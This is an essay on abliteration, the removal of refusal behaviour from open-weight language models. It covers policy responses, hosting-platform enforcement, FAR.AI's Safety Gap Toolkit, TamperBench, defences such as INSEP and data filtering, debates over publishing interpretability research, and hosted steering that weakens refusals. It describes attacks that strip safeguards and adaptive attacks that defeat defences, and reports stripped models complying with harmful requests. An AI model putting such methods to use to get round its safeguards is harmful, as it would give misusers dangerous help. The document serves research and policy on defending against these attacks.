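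The session showed convincingly that such models comply with harmful requests. It showed less about how much danger they add, since a fluent answer about a nuclear bomb may be wrong or freely available elsewhere. Neither Nickel's article nor the lawmakers' comments mention a check on the answers' accuracy. NCITE returned on 1 September to give a second demonstration, part of an all-day exhibition that lawmakers, their staff and other federal employees attended.

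Lawmakers' other measures mostly address different problems. In the same month as the first demonstration, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, opened an investigation into the security risks of adopting Chinese models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership*, 2026). The investigation is partly relevant to abliteration, because 38 percent of the uncensored uploads that 10a Labs found derive from Chinese models. But 57 percent derive from Western ones, and the most active accounts repackage both without distinction.

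In July 2026 two House members announced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Such an order could stop a hosted service but not copies of an open-weight model on people's own computers. The Trump administration has also set up a voluntary safety check for new models before release, but Gizmodo reports that open-source models are exempt.

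Hadley wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before releasing the weights, and to publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be the right response. He also wants companies that host models to check customers who use models without safeguards at scale. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, reacting to Abliteration.ai's launch, called it alarming that US companies could sell such capabilities without any regulation.

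For now, the hosting platforms' rules matter most in practice. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but it is unclear whether a model that simply refuses nothing counts as "designed" for that. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, users must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Read strictly, this requirement would cover many abliterated models, since those in Alice's test answered nearly every request in both areas.

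Enforcement has been selective. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same person still had other altered models on the site, including one that users could access only after accepting conditions, and that other uploaders were advertising models for cyberattacks. The company did not answer his questions about why it had removed only the one model. Arditi told him he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models.

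GitHub, which hosts Heretic, has a similar gap in its rules. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that promote using AI to make child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed. These bans do not clearly cover a general program for removing refusals that is presented as a way to end censorship.

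Removing individual models achieves little once other people have copied them. 10a Labs found that platforms could affect more of the supply by acting against a few large repackagers than against a thousand scattered producers, because three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says that copies of that account's 936 uploads persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

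### How the 2024 prediction has held up

Arditi's team predicted that its method would not substantially change the risk of releasing open-weight models. One reason it gave, that people had other ways to remove refusals, has held up well. Hadley cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1 percent. People who could not fine-tune a model could already download one that someone else had altered.

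The team's concession that the method "marginally lowers the bar" now looks like an understatement, because making an altered model used to be a technical project and now takes a single command. Much of that change came from Heretic, which came out about a year and a half after the preview. Weidmann might conceivably have automated fine-tuning if the finding had never appeared, but he automated abliteration, which needs no training data.

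People who only download finished models probably benefit mainly from a wider and more up-to-date choice. Hadley reports that people have removed refusal from large open-weight models within days of their release. This makes the paper's other forecast, that misuse could become a significant risk as models improved, more important than it was in 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

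Abliteration also adds less when the original model would rarely have refused. In Hadley's pilot, models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent. So a user willing to lie about their purpose gains less from a stripped model than the demonstrations in Congress suggested. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, attempted to develop exploits even with its safeguards in place, so there was little refusal to remove on that task.

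The evidence suggests that removing refusal now takes much less skill and that many more altered models are available, but it cannot establish whether harm has also increased. Hugging Face could help by publishing deduplicated download counts for abliterated and fine-tuned models separately, covering the months before and after Heretic's release. Police and prosecutors could record which model a suspect used and whether and how it had been altered. Hosted services such as Abliteration.ai could let independent researchers study anonymised samples of requests. The most useful evidence would come from cases where investigators can establish what a suspect tried first. The method has added to the risk if people turn to abliterated models after ordinary chatbots refuse them and had no fine-tuned model that would have served as well. The 2024 prediction was close to right if they already had a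 comparable model or could get the same help by rewording the request.

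## An openly released toolkit that measures what safeguards hold back

Arditi's team published its code to support a finding about how models work. In 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, released software that also removes refusal, but to measure how much a model's safeguards hold back. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes the package, which anyone can download. It removes a model's safeguards either by fine-tuning or by the method Arditi's team published in 2024, and runs the same tests on the model before and after.

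### How the toolkit defines the safety gap

The safety gap is how much a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" increase when someone removes its safeguards. This term means the model's ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, which requires both the knowledge and the willingness to answer.

The direct way to measure this would be to ask a model realistic questions about weapons or cyberattacks and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They multiply two substitutes instead:

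effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability after removal − capability as shipped

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions relate to dangerous work but are harmless enough to publish. The toolkit records which option the model rates as most likely, so a model that would have refused still gets a score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers. The team had a language model write 1,111 of these questions.

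Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, and complies with 5 percent of harmful requests as released and 90 percent once its safeguards are removed. Its capability rises from 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so its safety gap is 0.68.

### Why testing only the shipped model misleads

A low score on a test of the shipped model may mean that the model contains little of the relevant knowledge, or that it contains a great deal but refuses to answer. Although the difference hardly matters to an ordinary user, it matters a lot for an open-weight release, because an attacker can remove the refusal and keep the knowledge.

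Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence in 2025 that developers tested what their models could do without safeguards. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported how often Qwen-2.5 complied with requests about crime, fraud and similar subjects. As far as the team knew, neither company had tried to break the safeguards before testing. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. FAR.AI also argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report evaluations both with and without safeguards.

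Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested altered versions that it kept private. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The resulting model still scored below o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. That comparison gives a rough estimate of marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release.

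OpenAI's test was also more demanding than FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's toolkit removes refusals and measures what the model already knows, while Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach the model more. A developer who relied on the safety gap alone would miss whatever an attacker could teach the model.

### Llama-3 from 1 to 405 billion parameters

As a case study, the team measured the gap in five Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing the models' safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised the share of harmful biology questions they answered from under 5 percent for most models to as much as 95 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, complying much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

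The gap between stripped and shipped models widened with size, mainly because larger models contain more knowledge. If stripped versions of the smallest and largest models both complied 95 percent of the time, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81, with the difference due entirely to knowledge. Most shipped models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Anyone who tested only the shipped models would have seen almost no increase in danger between a model that runs on a phone and one that needs a rack of servers.

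The team also had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning usually lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The 2024 method left quality about the same, as Arditi's team had found.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges limits to these numbers. The study covers two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The other family, Qwen-2.5, showed the same pattern. The toolkit could not remove safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter model on the team's hardware, so the researchers fine-tuned a compressed version with separate code and did not try the 2024 method on it. The result for that model, the most striking point on the curve, therefore rests on one kind of removal. The researchers did not check whether answers to the harmful questions were correct, and they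 warn that multiplying accuracy by compliance could overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

Guessing also inflates the accuracy score. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still score about 0.25. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, which makes the smallest Llama's 55 percent look much less alarming. The upward trend in accuracy is more believable than any single score.

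### The case for open release and the AutoAttack comparison

FAR.AI released the toolkit so that outside researchers could check how fragile safeguards are and developers would have no excuse for skipping the test. In its announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), it also hoped to motivate stronger safeguards. It cited the precedent of AutoAttack, a standard attack that it credits with spurring more robust image recognition.

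The team released the toolkit openly but published its harmful test questions without answers, to avoid spreading dangerous information. The package still includes a small training set that pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, because fine-tuning needs one. In the paper's impact statement, the team writes about raising awareness and encouraging better safeguards but does not discuss misuse. The release probably added little risk, since both removal methods were already public, but the team did not estimate how much.

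AutoAttack addresses a different problem: researchers often tested defences for image classifiers with weak or badly tuned attacks, which made the defences look better than they were. These defences are meant to stop attacks that change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts a defence as beaten on an image if any of the four succeeds. The attacks' settings are fixed, so a researcher can't make a defence look good by tuning them badly.

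AutoAttack clearly improved measurement. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, report that it lowered almost all the robustness figures that defenders had originally published. Their public leaderboard, which is built on AutoAttack, has ranked more than 120 models. The evidence that AutoAttack led to better defences is weaker. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones and finds that recent robust models lose less accuracy than early ones, though the loss is still substantial after six years of work, especially on harder image datasets. Researchers used AutoAttack during those years, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement it caused.

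The toolkits also differ in their potential for misuse. Running AutoAttack on a benchmark classifier produces a set of mislabelled pictures, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit produces a working model that answers dangerous questions. FAR.AI's toolkit is also less of a standard than AutoAttack, because users choose and configure the removal method themselves.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later project whose team includes FAR.AI researchers, is closer to the precedent. It adopts the Safety Gap Toolkit's evaluation as one of several safety tests. The team ran nine attacks, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its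 most harmful attack, including five versions of Llama-3 8B that other researchers had hardened. As with AutoAttack, a shared test showed that defences were weaker than their inventors had claimed.

### Training refusals that are harder to remove

The 2024 attack prompted researchers to build defences. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) presented one of the earliest that targeted it directly. They suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because models refuse in short, formulaic sentences. So they trained three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals that gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined, and explained why. They added 5,711 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful. Then they abliterated the original and retrained models and asked each one 550 harmful questions.

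| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary training | Refusals after abliteration, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The new training lowered the models' MMLU scores by only about a point. Attacking the hardened models lowered scores more, with Llama-2 falling from 46.4 to 41.8. This helps defenders because an attacker who removes the refusals also gets a worse model. But the researchers tried only one type of attack, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and did not test whether harmful fine-tuning would undo the new refusals.

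Later work gives their hunch some support. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a case study of a 1-billion-parameter model that linked fragile refusal to repetitive opening words and found evidence that more varied openings make refusal harder to remove.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, built in redundancy more directly. They repeatedly found the direction that a model relied on to refuse, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and retrained the model until it could refuse without them. Jailbreak success fell by 90 to 97 percent across five models. These jailbreaks were prompts, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models would resist someone who edits their weights.

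The broadest comparison comes from J.P. Morgan's AI research group. Abliteration depends on harmful and harmless requests producing different activations along one direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model to reduce that difference while keeping its normal answers and refusals. They measure the difference as:

separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

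If the averages are 6 apart and each variance is 1, separability is 36 / 2 = 18. If the averages are only 1 apart, it falls to 0.5. The two groups then overlap so much that an attacker's estimate of the direction carries little information about refusal, and removing the estimated direction leaves most refusals in place.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five published attacks. One of the attacks was Heretic, the one-command abliteration program. On Qwen2.5 7B, Heretic raised harmfulness to 0.847 with no defence, compared with 0.171 with INSEP and 0.598 with the next-best defence that left the model working properly. They also calculated an overall score that penalises defences for making a model incoherent, evasive, overcautious or less knowledgeable. INSEP averaged 0.799 across the eight models, compared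 with 0.469 for the undefended models.

Each of the six rival defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. Some looked safe only because they had broken the model. One defended Llama would have ranked near the top in a test that counted only harmful answers, because it scored almost zero for harm, but it also refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

Only INSEP's inventors have tested it, and they chose the attacks. They did not test it against harmful fine-tuning or against an attacker who studies the defended model and then searches for a new direction. Attackers of this second kind have weakened a rival approach. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a quick edit that plants a false signal in a finished model, so that abliteration removes this decoy and leaves refusal intact. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), an attacker who adapts to the decoy restores the attack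 success rate to 65 percent.

Fine-tuning is probably the more serious omission. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, came second to INSEP in the J.P. Morgan comparison, but it was among the defences that failed in TamperBench, where most of the attacks were fine-tuning. A defence that holds up fairly well against abliteration can therefore still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, the older method.

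### Leaving the model with less to reveal

All these defences try to keep compliance low, but the safety gap can also be shrunk by lowering accuracy, so that a model stripped of its safeguards has little dangerous knowledge to share. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They scored about as well as chance on the harder version of the biology test, where a model can't compare the options.

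The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. This is still not a large obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would struggle more to obtain good training text, because the WMDP material cost over $200,000 to produce.

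Filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtering also does little to protect refusal itself, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because it works only for precise facts found in a small share of documents.

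The experiment used fairly weak models without chat training, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could carry out an attack. Some evidence suggests the approach could be taken further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering removes more of the targeted ability as models grow, though only up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects, so the result still needs testing on those.

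Publishing attacks on refusal has therefore led to defences, and the link is easier to trace than in AutoAttack's case. Abu Shairah's team set out to counter the 2024 method, and Brugere's team used Heretic to test INSEP. But defenders may not have needed ready-made software. Brugere and colleagues reproduced each attack from either its published description or its code, which suggests that a paper alone would sometimes have been enough. Defenders also benefit later than attackers, because developers have to build these protections in before releasing a model, whereas a new removal tool works immediately on models people have already downloaded.

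## The dispute over publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers were already arguing about how much of their work to publish a year before the refusal finding. On 21 April 2023, two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, posted *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field discuss their work. More than misuse by criminals, they feared that findings about how models work would help companies build stronger models (advances in "capabilities") faster than they would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

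That is a different danger from jailbreaking, so the exchange does not settle whether to release an activation-editing tool. But it was the field's most direct discussion of openness, and several of its arguments apply to these tools with little change.

### A case-by-case answer

Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there is no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published. In favour of publishing, they argued that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, that newcomers without contacts never see privately shared documents, and that researchers check their findings more carefully when others will read them.

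However, they also described three ways in which interpretability could speed up capabilities. A finding might improve models directly, a finding might inspire someone else's improvement, or a good tool might reduce the trial and error engineers need to refine a model. They had little evidence that any of this had happened. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that they were motivated by Anthropic's research on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This lack of evidence reassured them only a little, because they thought that as tools became more useful for safety, they would probably also become more useful for capabilities. Interpretability might have done no harm so far only because it was not yet useful for either.

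They recommended matching the audience to the risk. The options, from smallest audience to largest, are a private document for a few trusted colleagues, a specialist forum, a public preprint, and a major conference. A paper that finds one more circuit of a familiar kind could safely go to any of these audiences, while a basic insight into how neural networks compute should go to the trusted colleagues first. They advised caution by default because publication is irreversible. They also expected a few results to account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor findings without trouble has learned little about the effects of publishing a major one.

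The post included short statements from five other researchers. One, who signed only as Richard, would publish almost everything. Stephen Casper, who later led the review of open-weight risks, wrote that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda, who later supervised the refusal study, made a similar point but firmly opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics who would be happy to make models stronger, and he accepted that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard for such a field.

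Casper and Nanda were moving the decision about whether to publish from the end of a project to the beginning. That is sensible for a study with one foreseeable result, but harder to apply to a general editing tool, because its developers cannot know at the outset how everyone will use it.

### Does openness help a small field most?

One commenter objected that the post listed many minor considerations but neglected the main one, which was that very few people worked on interpretability compared with capabilities. A useful result would therefore speed up interpretability research noticeably but barely affect capabilities research. The commenter argued that withholding results would require strong evidence that interpretability in particular makes models more capable, and saw no such evidence.

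Another commenter replied with much the same argument that Lucius, one of the five researchers, had made in the post. The commenter said that current interpretability was harmless because it was not yet any good. Serious progress on alignment would require understanding a network such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, so well that researchers could write out by hand what it had learned and discard the network. The commenter argued that anyone who understood networks that well could also build better ones. "I think it's all one tech tree," the commenter wrote, comparing it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

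James Payor admired Anthropic's work on the circuits inside language models, but he expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful, because improving models seemed easier than understanding them and far more people were working on improving them. He thought such work had inspired Hyena, a model design. He suggested recruiting through invitation-only workshops. When someone asked how researchers could share results within a trusted cluster, he conceded that he mostly meant keeping them inside a single research group, and he had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations.

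The two camps largely agreed that interpretability had done little for capabilities as of 2023. They disagreed about what would happen if it succeeded. The small-field argument is convincing while results are modest, but the tech-tree argument gets stronger as they improve, and neither side offers a way to tell when it has become the stronger of the two.

### Soares's case for closing some results

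A few weeks before Hobbhahn and Chan's piece, Nate Soares, who then ran the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had tried to say when interpretability researchers should stop publishing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder it. But he expected that if interpretability ever advanced enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability improvements first, so researchers would have to start working in private before that happened.

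Soares wanted private research to be shared freely within a network across organisations, whose members would promise not to use what they learned to build more powerful models. He acknowledged that sharing less widely hinders research, and he thought it much more important for people working directly on capabilities to keep their results private.

The commenter 1a3orn argued that Soares was underestimating those drawbacks because he pictured interpretability as a search for a few big insights. A small group might find an insight in private, but interpretability also produces software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. 1a3orn gave the example of PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI researchers use to build and train models. If good interpretability tools made the capabilities expected in five years arrive six months sooner, 1a3orn would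 accept that in exchange for a world where everyone could easily look inside their models.

Another reply argued that researchers who take the danger seriously are the most likely to hold back, so the fastest progress might come from people who share everything and assume that safety requires no special effort.

Soares's proposal also requires researchers to recognise that a line of work is dangerous before it produces a harmful result. The commenter who wrote about the tech tree doubted that anyone can do this, and expected that the field would take years after publication to learn which insights had mattered. If the commenter is right, researchers who try to close their work just in time will often do so too late, and closing it much earlier has the drawbacks that 1a3orn described.

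### Which arguments apply to misuse

Anyone who runs a tool that removes refusals can do damage with it, while an insight that speeds up capabilities does damage through the few companies that can afford to train leading models. Several arguments about publishing are therefore stronger or weaker for these tools than for such insights.

The small-field reply relies on the premise that one more paper makes little difference to a capabilities field of many thousands of people. That premise does not carry over to activation-editing tools, because someone who wants a model to help with fraud may need only one working tool. Openness would still benefit interpretability researchers, who would gain from a shared tool even if criminals used it too.

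The tech-tree argument is stronger for activation-editing tools, and it applies sooner. The same edit can be used to study refusal and to remove it, so the risk doesn't depend on where the research might lead. The claim that weak interpretability is harmless also fails, because Arditi's team found an effective jailbreak without working out in detail how models refuse.

Hobbhahn and Chan's advice about irreversible decisions applies unchanged to releasing editing tools, as does their warning that a few releases will cause most of the harm. Even many harmless editing libraries would have been poor evidence about the effects of a program that removes a model's refusals with one command.

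Soares's network would find it somewhat easier to prevent misuse than to prevent faster capabilities progress, at least at the start. Its members could share their findings with nearly every professional in the field and exclude only the public. Preventing faster capabilities progress would require them to keep their findings from the rest of their own companies, which employ some of the best interpretability researchers. But a single member could end the protection against misuse by posting the files online, whereas a leaked insight about model design matters only if a company capable of using it notices.

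1a3orn's objection is the one that fits editing tools best, because it was about tools in the first place.

### The argument for controlled release

Nobody in the 2023 exchange set out a full argument for restricting a tool because of misuse. It can be put in four premises:

1. The tool adds to what misusers can already do.
2. If its makers held it back, misusers would not soon get an equivalent.
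3. Open release would help defenders less than it helps attackers.
4. Restricted access would keep most of the tool's research value.

If all four are true, a controlled release does more good than an open one. If either of the first two is false, there is little harm to prevent. If either of the last two is false, restriction may prevent some harm but still have drawbacks that outweigh that benefit.

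The first question about releasing a tool is whether it adds any risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to answer this question for open-weight models. An assessor names a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is without open models and which defences exist, and only then looks for evidence of what open models add. The assessor then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier research on misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Many of the studies had not compared open models with existing technology.

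By this standard, most editing tools look harmless. Arditi's team made a similar comparison when it pointed to fine-tuning, and misusers can now download thousands of altered models without using any tool themselves. This is a strong argument against restricting another program that removes refusals from ordinary models, but a weaker one against restricting a tool that does something existing tools cannot. For example, a program that defeated the newer defences would give misusers access to models that abliteration currently leaves mostly intact. If nobody has measured what a tool adds, its makers should not assume that it adds nothing.

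The premise about rebuilding is the weakest of the four. Only one capable person has to write an activation-editing tool and put it online, even if most would-be misusers could not write it themselves. Withholding the code therefore delays misuse only until the first programmer rebuilds the tool and shares it, and a published paper speeds up that work. A toolmaker who publishes the full method may gain very little by withholding the code.

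Even so, the delay can be longer than expected. About a year and a half passed between the first public code for removing refusals and the release of Heretic. Everything needed to build Heretic was available throughout, but apparently nobody had bothered to make removing refusals so easy. The usefulness of such a delay depends on what defenders do with it. A developer about to release a new open-weight model could use the time to train in refusals that are harder to remove, but for a model that people have already downloaded, the delay only postpones the problem.

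### Does publication favour attackers or defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that AI researchers had borrowed much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence. The software's maker can usually write a fix and send it to customers, and the threat of publicity gives it a reason to hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing their own work will also favour defence.

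In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they have the resources to look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to deploy everywhere it is needed.

Whether publishing a tool that removes refusals favours attackers or defenders depends on the kind of model. A company that serves a model from its own machines is in roughly the position of a software vendor, since it can give every customer a fix at once. Developers cannot recall or repair open-weight models already in circulation, so publishing a removal tool for them clearly favours attackers.

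Defenders of openness can answer that future models matter most, because they will be more capable. Published attacks on refusal have already led researchers to build defences, and nobody can trust a defence that outsiders have had no chance to break. Amodei suggests that developers who could look inside their models might be able to block jailbreaks systematically, instead of dealing with them as they come up. If open tools helped developers do this sooner, the benefit could far exceed the harm from a few more altered models.

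This is a good reason to give defenders the tools, but it isn't enough to justify giving them to everybody, because vetted defenders would also have them under gated access. The comparison between attackers and defenders then depends on how much useful defensive work would come from people whom the gatekeeper would reject or who would never apply.

### What restricted access costs research

Controlled release may exclude people who are more important than a gatekeeper would guess. Arditi was an independent researcher when he worked on refusal, and a gatekeeper who admitted only staff of universities and large companies would have excluded him. In the 2023 discussion, Payor had no ready solution for independent researchers, but he wondered about a preprint site or forum where authors choose whom to discuss their work with. He also suggested a scheme to help independents find each other or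 groups they trust, and perhaps a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities without the authors' permission. Another participant, who taught mathematics at the University of Melbourne, wanted to recruit academics and their students aggressively and expected them to choose topics that interested them or brought them status. Such academics and students will probably not apply to try a tool they have barely heard of.

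1a3orn described another loss. An open library improves through small contributions from strangers, and a provider cannot see the bug reports that outsiders would have sent if the library were open.

A toolmaker can avoid much of this loss by restricting less. Most interpretability research has nothing to do with refusal, so the makers of a general library could publish it in full and restrict only the material that makes misuse easy, such as a script that strips refusals automatically or a set of ready-made refusal vectors. Students could still patch activations for the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, and outsiders could still fix bugs. Only researchers who study refusal would have to apply, and they are few enough that a provider could consider each one properly, including those without an institution. The claim that restricted access keeps most of the research value is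 therefore plausible for narrow restrictions but doubtful for broad ones.

The restrictions that hinder research least are often the easiest to get around, so a narrow restriction may not prevent much misuse. If the general library makes it easy to write the withheld script, someone will soon write it.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model to help them do something harmful, and 400 of them succeed with existing methods. If the makers of a new tool release it openly, 460 succeed. If they give it only to vetted researchers, 410 succeed, because a few misusers pass the vetting or borrow a copy.

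| Release (all figures invented) | Misusers who succeed, out of 1,000 | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 |
| Open | 460 | 460 − 400 = 60 |
| Gated | 410 | 410 − 400 = 10 |

There would be 460 successes a year after an open release, but the release would cause only 60 of them, since the other 400 would have happened anyway. Gating would reduce those 60 additional successes to 10, preventing 50 a year. These results depend on how many people can already succeed with existing methods. If that number were 455 and an open release raised it to 460, the release would add only 5 successes, and gating could prevent at most those 5.

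Now suppose that six months after the gated release, someone else independently builds and publishes an equivalent tool. From then on, misusers succeed at the same rate as if the original had been open. Gating has prevented half a year's worth of the difference, or 25 successes, and it prevents none in later years. If the same 1,000 people never stop trying, gating has only delayed those successes by six months.

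The risk of a leak also reduces gating's advantage over open release. If there is a 20 percent chance that an approved user posts the files on the first day, the expected marginal risk of gating is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, and the advantage falls from 50 to 40.

Defensive benefits can reverse the result. An open release could let outsiders invent a protection that vetted researchers would have missed. If developers adopted it and it stopped more than 50 of the 460 successes a year (about 11 percent), the open release would be the safer choice. The protection would take time to reach new models, so an open release could do more harm than gating in its first year or two but less over ten years.

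The example counts every success equally, but real decisions should not. The 60 extra people are by definition those who could not succeed with existing methods, so they may on average be less able to carry out a complicated crime than the 400 who could. But if even one of them succeeded in a mass-casualty attack, the harm would outweigh all the petty frauds in the table. A toolmaker following the framework of Kapoor and colleagues would make a separate estimate for each threat, and might reasonably release a tool that mainly increased spam but restrict access to one that helped with weapons. This is difficult with refusal removal because the same edit usually makes a model comply with both kinds of request.

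## Activation steering offered as a hosted service

Hosting an editing tool avoids the leaks that weaken gated access. But a hosted service still needs limits on use, even if all its customers are honest, because steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals without the customer noticing.

### Harmless edits can weaken refusal

Hosted steering services often rely on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of "features". Each feature has its own direction and tends to become active when the text involves one recognisable thing, such as Python code or Portuguese. Roughly:

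activation = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + remainder

The user steers the model by raising or lowering the strength of a feature, and the service puts the altered activation back into the computation. A user who raises the feature labelled "Portuguese" presumably wants replies in Portuguese. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that raising this feature in Llama-3.1 8B did make the model reply in Portuguese, but the steered model also answered a harmful request it had previously refused.

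To see how common this was, they took 100 harmful requests in ten categories, all of which the unsteered models refused. They steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 1,000 random directions each. Compliance rose from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. Llama reached 13 percent on requests involving fraud. Across all ten categories, Llama averaged 4.6 percent and Qwen2.5 averaged 3.8 percent. A separate model graded the answers and counted gibberish as safe. When people checked the grades, they found that 94 percent of the answers labeled harmful were harmful.

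Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with 1,000 features from an SAE, and the average was again 4.6 percent. In a narrower test with a single request, features did 1 to 4 percentage points more damage than random directions, so it is fair to call the two comparable. The steering was mild enough that Llama lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A customer who checked only the quality of ordinary answers would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

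A rate below 5 percent matters more once a steered model is open to the public. Suppose a company steers its chatbot towards a certain tone, and 1,000 visitors make requests like those in the study. At the average rate, about 46 of them would get a harmful answer, though neither the company nor the steering provider intended this. The unsteered model would have refused every request.

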